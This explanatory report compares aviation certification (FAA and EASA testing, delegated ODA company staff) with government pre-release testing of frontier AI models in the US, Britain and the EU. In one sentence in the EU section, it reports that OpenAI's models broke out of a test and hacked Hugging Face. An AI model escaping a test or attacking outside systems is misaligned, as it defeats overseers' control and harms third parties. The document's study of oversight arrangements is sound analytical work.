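# Who tests before release: aviation regulators, delegated company staff and government AI institutes

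## Four ways to arrange testing before release

In aircraft certification, a government approves an aircraft design before the type enters ordinary service. The manufacturer has to prove that the design meets published safety rules, and officials, or people acting for them, have to agree. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also go through tests before release, called pre-deployment testing. In the United States and Britain, this testing does not lead to a certificate. The developer tests its own model, a government institute may also test it if the developer agrees, and the developer then decides whether to release it.

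Aviation and AI both use a mix of government and company testers, but they differ in who has the authority to approve or refuse a release. Aviation has exact terms for who holds that authority.

### Two certificates

A type certificate is the government's approval of the design of an aircraft model, such as the Airbus A320, not of any single aircraft. The company asking for it, usually the manufacturer, is the applicant. *Type Certification* (2023), the order that certification staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use, lists what the certificate includes: the type design (drawings, specifications, materials and processes), the operating limitations, and the regulations the design had to meet.

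A type certificate approves an aircraft's design but doesn't give permission to operate the aircraft. As the textbook *Airworthiness* explains, that permission comes from an airworthiness certificate, which applies to one individual aircraft. Under the federal statute that OpenJurist reproduces, the FAA issues this certificate after inspecting the aircraft and finding that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

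Testing an AI model before release is comparable to the testing done for an aircraft's type certificate. Unlike aircraft of the same type, copies of an AI model are exactly identical, so there is little point in inspecting each one.

### Showing and finding compliance

The regulations split the work of getting a type certificate into two separate jobs. The applicant "shows" that the design meets a rule, and the regulator, or someone acting for it, "finds" that it does.

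Stall speed, the speed below which an aeroplane's wings no longer produce enough lift to hold it up, is a simple example. A low stall speed lets a pilot land slowly. US regulations have a class for small, simple aircraft called the primary category. A powered aeroplane qualifies only if it has one engine, stalls at 61 knots (about 113 km/h) or less in its landing configuration, and meets a few other limits, such as a maximum of four seats and, for a landplane, a maximum weight of 2,700 pounds.

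Suppose the manufacturer's pilots slow the aircraft until it stalls, repeat the test enough times to trust the result, and get 58 knots. The company shows compliance by writing up the flights and calculations and certifying that the aircraft meets the requirements. The FAA finds compliance when it examines the evidence, perhaps sends its own pilot to repeat the stalls, and concludes that the aircraft stalls at or below 61 knots. Even if the 58-knot figure is correct, the manufacturer cannot get a certificate until someone with the FAA's authority agrees that the aircraft complies.

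Airliners have no such limit on stall speed, and most of their requirements are harder to check than a single number, but the division of labour is the same. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR (the online text of US regulations), the applicant for an airliner certificate submits the type design, test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the design meets the standards and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The second finding lets the agency refuse a design that satisfies every specific rule but is still dangerous.

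The applicant also knows the rules in advance. Early in a project, the FAA fixes the certification basis, the list of regulations that the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) places this step well before the test phase, so both sides know what would count as passing before any certification test is flown.

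### The four bodies

The FAA belongs to the US Department of Transportation. It sets airworthiness standards, finds compliance with them and issues the certificates.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the EU under rules that closely resemble the American ones. For each project, it decides which compliance work to check itself and how deeply, which it calls its level of involvement.

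Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading AI models before and after release and advises the government on what it learns. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and has had three names in under three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) remarked on the new name in late October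 2026. The latest change presumably follows from a September 2026 executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

AISI and CAISSI are not regulators like the FAA, because a model does not need their approval before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISSI's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISSI's independence is also in some doubt. The Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that the White House had recently drawn CAISSI officials into reporting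 informally to one of its offices.

### The four arrangements

When the regulator runs the test, government pilots fly the aircraft. The applicant has normally flown the tests already and submitted a report, and the FAA chooses which tests its own people will repeat. It then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which permits official certification inspections and flight tests to begin. In the stall example, a government employee is in the cockpit watching the airspeed fall towards 58 knots.

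The FAA can't do this for everything. According to its own order, heavy workloads limit staff involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". Much of the rest is done under delegated authority, the power to make official findings, which the regulator gives to people outside the agency and can take back. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* oversees companies that issue certificates and carry out certain inspections on the agency's behalf. A company employee who makes findings for the FAA is called an ODA unit member. In the stall example, an engineer paid by the manufacturer reads the test report and signs the finding, but can't change the 61-knot limit.

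Delegation became controversial after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had made many of the findings used to approve the plane, and critics asked whether the FAA had let Boeing assess its own plane.

AISI and CAISSI, both government institutes, also test AI models before release, but they depend on developers agreeing to give them access. By May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the underlying model can do. This makes sense for judging dangerous capabilities, but the tested version may therefore differ on purpose from the one the public gets. In aviation, the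 test aircraft normally has to match the design that the applicant wants approved.

These testers mostly lack a fixed limit like the 61-knot stall speed. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale has run roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway, as FedScoop reported. No American or British rule sets a DualChem score that would keep a model off the market. A low stall speed is plainly good, but high accuracy on DualChem could make a model more useful for teaching chemistry or for helping someone do harm, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy is too much.

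The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. But it had not released the text by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether the framework contained any thresholds.

In self-testing, the developer's own staff test the model against criteria that the developer has mostly chosen, and its management decides what to do about the results. This happens whether or not a government body also tests the model. Recent American policy has leaned towards self-testing. In September 2026 President Trump brought technology executives together to sign what *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Some developers also agree to have private outside assessors test their models, but these assessors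 hold no government authority.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who employs the tester | Whose standard applies | Who decides | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run by the regulator | The regulator's test staff, usually after the applicant has flown its own tests | The regulator | Public airworthiness rules | The regulator | No type certificate until the applicant resolves the problem |
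| Findings delegated to company staff | Company staff, with an ODA unit member conducting or witnessing the test, or reviewing the results | The applicant | The same public rules | The ODA unit member on that finding; the FAA on the type certificate | No type certificate until the applicant resolves the problem |
| Government tests by the developer's consent | AISI or CAISSI staff | The government | The institute's own methods, with no legal pass mark | The developer | The institute tells the developer, which may fix the model, delay it or release it |
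| Self-testing | The developer's staff | The developer | Mostly the developer's own, within whatever the law requires | The developer | Whatever the developer's policies and managers settle on |

The employment column is a poor guide to the rest of the table. The ODA unit member and the AI developer's test team both work for the company whose product they are judging, but the ODA unit member matches the government test pilot on the standard and on the consequences of a bad result. An AISI evaluator and an FAA test pilot are both public employees, yet only the pilot's bad report can hold up the product without the company's agreement.

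### Why self-testing is not delegation

The term "delegated regulation" only loosely fits AI companies' testing of their own models, although people sometimes use it as though governments had handed over the job the way the FAA hands findings to Boeing. An ODA unit member uses public authority to check compliance with a public rule. Under the FAA order, an authorised designee can generally do tasks assigned to an agency engineer or test pilot. The resulting finding is the government's, regardless of who pays the person who signed it.

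A developer's test team has no public authority. Its power to hold back a model comes from the company's management, which can also overrule the team or rewrite its criteria, within the limits of the law. If the team concludes that a model is safe, that conclusion counts as the company's opinion of its own product. It may well be correct, since the people who built the model often know more about it than any outsider, as aircraft manufacturers do about their aircraft.

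Self-testing is therefore closer to the applicant's own test programme, which every aircraft manufacturer has to carry out before the FAA's official flight tests begin. Both involve showing compliance without a finding of compliance. The comparison is still a little generous to AI, because the aircraft manufacturer has to comply with a rule that somebody else set. If the stall example worked like AI self-testing, the manufacturer would choose its own maximum stall speed, fly the test, judge the result and start selling the aircraft.

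There is a case for the looser usage, because a test engineer at an AI company and an ODA unit member at an aircraft manufacturer can face much the same pressure from a manager with a launch date, and aviation's experience of that pressure is relevant to both. But the remedies differ. The FAA can narrow or withdraw a company's delegated authority and make the findings itself, because the authority was originally the agency's. A government that loses confidence in an AI developer's self-testing has no delegated authority to withdraw. It would first need a rule for models to meet and the legal power to find that they meet it.

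## Securing the right to test

A manufacturer that wants a type certificate is legally required to give aviation regulators access to the aircraft. AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the legal power to demand access to a model, but developers don't need its approval before release.

### In aviation, access comes with the application

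The American rule, section 21.33 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 21.33), requires each applicant to let the FAA make "any inspection and any flight and ground test necessary to determine compliance" (eCFR, *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests*). The rule dates from 1964, and the FAA last amended it in 2009.

The section contains no fine for refusing, and one is hardly necessary. A manufacturer can turn the inspectors away, but it won't get a type certificate, because the FAA can't find that the design complies without the tests it considers necessary.

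Section 21.33 also requires the applicant to show, before an official test, that the aircraft's materials, parts and construction match the proposed design. The applicant then can't change the aircraft before the FAA tests it, unless the FAA agrees. In the stall example, the company could not measure 58 knots with one wing and then fit a different one the night before the government pilot arrived.

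EASA has similar rights under its own certification rules, known as Part 21. Point 21.A.33 requires the applicant to let EASA review any data on compliance and "witness or carry out any test or inspection" that the applicant does to demonstrate it. To get a type certificate, the applicant must complete those inspections and tests and then declare that the design complies. Under point 21.A.9, anyone who holds or has applied for a certificate must also open its facilities, records, data and processes to the regulator, and arrange the same access at its partners, suppliers and subcontractors. EASA describes this in its guidance as "full and free access".

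Britain kept an almost identical rule after leaving the EU system. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *21.A.8 Access and investigation* requires an applicant to let the CAA perform or witness any flight or ground test it needs. The British government has no such right over new AI models and has to ask before testing one.

All these rights start with an application. The manufacturer wants something that only the regulator can grant, and must give the regulator access to get it. AI developers in the United States and Britain don't apply for anything before a release, so a law that simply copied 21.33 would bind none of them. Lawmakers would have to attach the duty to something else, such as offering the model for sale.

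### The American agreements

CAISI's access began in 2024, when its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements neither provided for public transparency about the testing nor covered every frontier developer.

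In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had also renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings.

Government testing depends on the developer's consent. No federal statute obliges a company to sign an agreement, and NIST announced no penalty for staying out. Meta had still not signed in late June 2026, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others were doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In September Meta signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. But that pact focuses on independent audits and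 companies' internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and it doesn't give government testers a right to the model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most capable models.

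The scheme starts with a classified benchmark for what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

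The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. An earlier draft, which Trump walked away from in May, allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If those partners got the model three weeks before everyone else, the government could have it up to 51 days before the public did.

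The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to make a pathogen would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

The threshold is secret, whereas in aviation the applicant and the regulator settle the list of rules early in the project. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it could for an ordinary federal standard. Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate, since their own governments may object to their giving a model to an American intelligence agency. Some secrecy is defensible because a published hacking benchmark would be easier to train for, but it makes the scheme hard for outsiders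 to judge.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that bars agencies from treating the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress can still legislate, and at least one House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

Companies can decline to take part without penalty, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. But as the agencies finished their work in July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. The doubt is reasonable, since the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the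 Congressional Research Service noted. A developer thinking of refusing would have to consider what else the government might do to it. That pressure can secure access for testers, but it is much less predictable than 21.33 and could change with the next administration or sooner.

### Britain's argument over compulsion

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued that AISI has been highly effective, but that its way of working, which relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, is now under threat.

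At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers voluntarily agreed to submit new models for testing. MPs on the Commons science and technology committee were soon concerned by reports in Politico that the institute had been unable to get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that didn't submit its models (UKAuthority, *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*), a mild penalty that needs no new law.

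In its reply to the committee, the government went further and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and a statutory institute can still lack the power to demand models.

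By 2026 the government had become more cautious. In April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that AISI had tested more than 30 models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July he told MPs that AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. In August, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

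A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. On 18 November the Commons business committee published a list of ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It lists the missing power to halt a deployment as a separate gap. The distinction is useful because a law could give AISI the right to test every model without giving anyone the right to stop its deployment, whereas an aviation regulator has both powers.

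The government replied in late November that international principles should come before a British bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the option of acting earlier at home.

The argument resumed within days, when the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called on developers on 5 December to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so a law that only Britain adopted could leave the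 country without the technology.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. The FAA can insist on tests because no airliner maker can give up the American market, but an AI company might well decide it can do without the British market for a few months.

But the risk looks smaller for a duty to provide access than for a duty to wait for approval. The three developers that Narayan named already give AISI their models, so a law requiring this would change little of what they do, though they might still dislike the legal liability and the precedent for other countries. The developers most likely to object are the ones that don't cooperate now. Some of those release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so British users could probably get them even if the developer objected to the law. A testing duty would also be very hard to enforce against such a company if it had no business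 in Britain.

### The European Union's power to demand a model

The EU has taken the risk that Reynolds wants to avoid. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the EU AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Article 91 allows the Commission's AI Office to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to require access to a model and evaluate it. Article 93 allows the Office to order corrective measures, and Article 101 allows the Commission to impose fines. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but the powers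 over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

Article 92 is the closest AI equivalent to 14 CFR 21.33, though it is narrower. In the text adopted in 2024, the Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The FAA doesn't need such a reason, because its right to test applies to every applicant from the start.

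The Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model in Europe, so a model can be released without one if the Commission doesn't ask.

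So far the Commission seems to have used only the lightest of these powers. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has apparently not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model. Staffing may be part of the reason. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), far fewer than AISI's technical staff.

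The Commission's powers also don't guarantee that it will hear about a problem first. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its authority more actively.

### A refusal, and an offer two days before launch

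Suppose a company plans to launch a product on a Thursday. It could refuse to let the government test the product at all, or it could hand the product over on the Tuesday before.

| System | The company refuses | The company offers access two days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | No type certificate | The launch waits until the FAA has finished the tests it needs |
| EASA | No type certificate | The launch waits, and the company may have to repeat tests that EASA had decided to witness |
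| United States, AI | The company can launch | CAISSI tests for two days, and the company can launch |
| Britain, AI | The company can launch | AISI tests for two days, and the company can launch |
| European Union, AI | The Commission can demand access, fine the company and restrict the model | The company can launch, and the Commission can continue its evaluation afterwards |

An aircraft manufacturer has a strong reason to invite the regulator early, because a late offer mainly hurts the manufacturer. EASA expects applicants to announce tests well in advance, and if the company has already run a test that EASA meant to watch, it may have to repeat the test. Every week of delay costs the manufacturer money, while the regulator's staff carry on with other work.

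Under the American and British arrangements for testing AI, the delay hurts the tester. AISI can ask for more time, complain to ministers or tell the public what happened. CAISI can ask the White House to pressure the company, as the White House did with Meta. Neither can postpone the Thursday launch. A two-day offer doesn't conflict with Executive Order 14409, because two days falls within the order's "up to 30 days".

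Two days is very little time for testing. In July 2026 AISI completed 122 runs in one four-day set of cyber tests. At that pace it would complete about 60 runs by Thursday, all on a single type of risk, with no time to study the results or wait for the company to fix anything. The company could still say truthfully that AISI had tested the model before release, so a short offer may be worse for the public than an open refusal, after which people would at least know that nobody from the government had checked.

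The company could also supply an unfinished version on Tuesday and launch a different one on Thursday. The executive order has no equivalent of the aviation rule against changing the aircraft before the test.

In Europe, a company that refuses a formal request from the Commission for access faces a fine and may lose the European market. But the Commission has to ask first, and most of its remedies come after the launch. That may be good enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because "released models cannot be recalled", as Metreweli said in the speech that Constantin (2026) covered in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

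### Should access stay voluntary?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. By the spring of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart had completed dozens of evaluations, when the Commission couldn't yet compel access to any model. If governments had waited for legislation, they would have learned far less about frontier models and would probably have written worse laws.

Supporters also argue that companies are more candid with a partner than with an enforcer. A developer that trusts a government institute may give it unreleased models, versions without safeguards and informal help from engineers. Once the law sets a minimum, company lawyers may make sure testers get no more than that. This argument has some merit, but aviation is a partial counterexample. EASA's rules require applicants to report unexpected difficulties during testing and to help the regulator investigate, so the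 law can require much more than basic access.

An institute can also change a voluntary agreement far more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters because the systems that need testing keep changing. A law written in 2023 might have given AISI the right to question a chatbot, but by 2026 AISI also needed to test agents that use tools, hold passwords and act on the internet.

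Voluntary access is most likely to fail for the models that most need an outside check. A company that expects a good result loses little by cooperating, but one that is worried about its model or racing a competitor to release has more reason to refuse. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short.

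Dependence on goodwill can also affect the testers. An institute that publishes a harsh report or asks for another month of testing may not get the company's next model. There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has softened a finding for this reason. FAA test pilots don't face this risk, because Boeing can't withhold its next airliner from the FAA over a harsh report.

On balance, voluntary access was the right way to start, but it is a weak permanent arrangement. A government could keep the present agreements for everyday work and reserve a legal power to compel access when a developer refuses or offers too little time. The law would need to specify whether testers get the bare model or the full agent with its tools, which version they test, and for how many days. It would also need a penalty large enough that a company would rather postpone a launch than pay.

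## Dividing the work between regulator and manufacturer

Even a regulator with the right to test everything on an aircraft has to choose what to test. The FAA and EASA both leave most of the checking to the manufacturer's engineers and keep a small part for themselves. The two agencies choose that part differently, and the engineers' signatures have a different legal status in each system.

### Why regulators delegate

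The obvious reason for regulators to delegate work is that they don't have enough people. The US government has used private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927. The FAA (2005) rule that created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme noted that the government's certification work had grown five-fold in the 50 years to the early 1990s. Designees, people outside the agency with delegated authority, cost the FAA little because manufacturers mostly pay them. Staff shortages still matter. When the FAA extended ODA to some pilot-certification work in 2025, the business aviation association NBAA (2025) welcomed the change partly because some operators wait a long time for an FAA inspector to conduct a pilot check.

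The other reason is that the manufacturer knows its design better than anyone else. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the working paper behind the 2010 article *Trust and technology*, the sociologist John Downer argued that this gap in knowledge would force the FAA to delegate, no matter how many people it hired.

Downer's main example is a crude-sounding test that the FAA requires before it certifies a jet engine, in which testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to hit the engine's most vulnerable point, so somebody has to work out where that is. On most modern engines it is the front edge of a fan blade, but with a heavier or faster bird it could be the root of the blade. The FAA chose a bird speed of 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the highest speed allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on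 the blade, but the pilots' union doubted this. The answer depends on how particular blades break, and bird speed is only one setting in one test of one part of the aircraft.

The FAA has relied on insiders, known as designees, for much of this work. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under its two main certification branches rose by 330%, while its own certification staff grew by 31%. By 1992 there were about 11 designees for each member of that staff, up from three in 1980. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90% to 95% of all regulatory activities.

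According to Downer, the FAA can't judge most of the aircraft directly, so it judges the competence and honesty of the people who can. It relies partly on the gossip its staff hear from dealing with engineers every day. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation, which replaces a technical problem with a social one.

### Does the argument hold up?

The pattern of delegation partly supports Downer. When the FAA certified the Boeing 747-400 in the late 1980s, the branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans. Branches that dealt with familiar subjects, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. If the FAA had delegated only because it was busy, the amount would probably have been about the same in every technical field. An internal review also found that FAA staff didn't know the aircraft's flight management system well enough to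 contribute usefully to its test requirements.

Downer goes further and claims that the FAA would be badly placed to judge aircraft "even with infinite resources". That is harder to accept, because the FAA never came close to hiring the experts it said it needed. It set up a programme to regain some expertise by employing in-house specialists, and identified 23 fields that each needed one. By 1998 it had authorised 11 posts and filled eight. A later review of 90 certification engineers found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported their certification work, while many had taken management courses. Downer takes the training records as a sign that the FAA's real job is managing people, but they could equally be a sign that the agency had let its expertise decline.

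Regulators can also make some findings with very little inside knowledge. For example, a government pilot can find that an aircraft stalls at 58 knots without understanding the wing as well as its designers do.

Judging people instead of machines also takes technical knowledge. One engineer told Downer that the best way to tell competent engineers from those who merely "talk a good game" is to ask their peers. Downer thinks FAA staff can judge engineers this way if they know enough to follow the specialists' discussions and see whom the specialists respect. This would probably catch a weak engineer, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake made by a whole well-respected team.

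Delegation also creates a conflict of interest because, as Downer points out, manufacturers depend on getting new designs to market to survive. Several official reviews dismissed this concern on the grounds that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 suggests why. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane, few bought its successor, and the company ended up merging with Boeing. But a missed certification date costs a manufacturer money immediately, while the lost sales from an unsafe design might be five years away.

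Downer is right about how the FAA works, at least for complex systems, but less convincing on whether it has to work that way. If a regulator's main safeguard is its judgement of people, as Downer argues, then choosing those people is the last job it should delegate, but the FAA began delegating it in 2005.

The argument is weaker for AI. In later work comparing jetliners with nuclear plants, Downer warned that aviation's way of managing reliability is highly specific to aviation. An AI developer knows how it trained its model, but nobody designed the model's behaviour part by part, so the developer's staff don't know the model the way a blade designer knows a blade. AI tests are also easier to repeat, because an outside tester with good access can run the same model thousands of times, while the FAA can't destroy an unlimited number of engines. A government institute therefore has less excuse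 than the FAA for lacking expertise in the technology it tests.

### From individual designees to company units

In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual designees. The most important for aircraft design is the Designated Engineering Representative (DER). DERs are typically manufacturers' employees with 15 to 20 years' experience who work on the same aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominated them, but the FAA chose, trained and supervised them.

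From the 1950s the agency also delegated some work to whole organisations, through several programmes added one at a time. The 2005 rule merged these into the ODA programme. A company that receives authority under ODA, called the ODA holder, sets up an ODA unit of at least two people to do the work. The FAA expected many individual designees at larger companies to give up their personal status and join their employer's unit.

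The rule also shifted the choice of unit members to the company, and the FAA did not regard them as its own appointees. A company would send the FAA the names of proposed members, and the FAA could object before the company fully evaluated them. The FAA would review the company's choices until the company had shown that it could choose well. After that, the agency expected some experienced companies to select members without FAA review of the members' qualifications.

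Boeing, Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association thought even this was too much FAA involvement. They argued that the FAA should not review individuals, since it had decided to oversee companies as systems. Two unions, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, opposed the whole rule. One commenter predicted that overseeing "systems" would weaken the FAA's technical oversight and eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that overseeing systems would free staff for more critical work, and that the approvals it got from delegated organisations were as good as its own.

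After a 2020 reform law, the FAA took back much of the choice by approving the unit members selected by companies with authority over type certificates. It also assigned FAA advisers to engineering and flight-test unit members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. According to the FAA's *Crosswalk*, a guide to how older policies fit into the new rules, both measures are now part of Order 8100.15C, the current ODA order. The draft that the FAA (2024) put out for comment extended the advisers to all companies with authority over type certificates.

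| Period | Who proposes the person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Individual designees | Usually the manufacturer | The FAA |
| ODA under the 2005 rule | The company | The company, with FAA review until the company has proved itself |
| ODA for type certificates today | The company | The FAA approves the company's choice |

The FAA has therefore kept the company unit but returned to something like the old way of staffing it. The change applies to type-certificate work, one of eight kinds of ODA listed in the FAA's *General ACODA Briefing*. Others cover production, parts and repairs. DERs still exist, although the trade association NATA expects the new order to reduce the number of individual designees over time (*FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135*, 2025).

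### How a company gets an ODA and keeps it

The legal basis for delegation is section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code, which lets the head of the FAA delegate to a "qualified private person" any matter related to issuing certificates, including the tests and inspections behind them. A company counts as a person. The detailed rules are in 14 CFR Part 183, under which designees are "representatives of the Administrator". When designees do delegated work, they are legally separate from their employer and must follow the FAA's policies.

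A company applying to the FAA for an ODA has to show experience with both the work it wants to do and the FAA's procedures. The organisation itself must have this experience, so a new firm that hired 20 veteran designees would not qualify until they had worked together, and with the FAA, long enough to show what they could do as a group. Even a qualified company is not entitled to an ODA. The FAA also considers whether it needs the help and has the staff to supervise the company, so a shortage of inspectors can count both for and against delegation.

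The FAA must then approve the procedures manual. The unit may perform only the functions that the manual lists, within the limits it sets. The *ODA Manual* (2023) of Genesys Aerosystems, an avionics manufacturer, devotes about three pages to selecting unit members, three to training them and 13 to the company's audits of itself, according to its table of contents. The company can make some small changes to its manual without asking the FAA, but only if the manual already names that type of change.

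The company must then staff the unit with at least one administrator, who runs it, and people with enough expertise to make the findings. In 2005 the FAA declined to require unit members to have the same training as its own engineers, partly because some members do narrow, repetitive jobs such as approving burn tests on materials.

Since March 2026, unit members have also needed ethics training. Congress required it in 2024, and the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026) sets the details. New members and administrators must complete the course within 60 business days of appointment and repeat it every year. Anyone who misses it can't do delegated work until they complete it. The course covers professional duties, how to report safety concerns, and the law against interfering with unit members. It must also state that safety is the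 company's highest priority.

The company writes this course, which is a little odd because much of it covers what to do when the company pressures the people taking it. The FAA team that oversees the company reviews the course first, and then the FAA's central ODA office does. The notice allowed 194 days for the whole process, until mid-September 2026. After that, the FAA could extend the deadline or begin to suspend the company's authority.

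The Organization Management Team oversees the company. Order 8100.15C, which the FAA issued on 1 October 2025, changed how the team works. Under the previous order, the team carried out a large periodic audit and wrote annual supervision records. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) describes the replacement, a continuing programme of checks spread over one to four years, depending on how complex the company's authority is and how well the company has performed. The checks cover eight areas, including the manual, training, internal audits and the delegated work.

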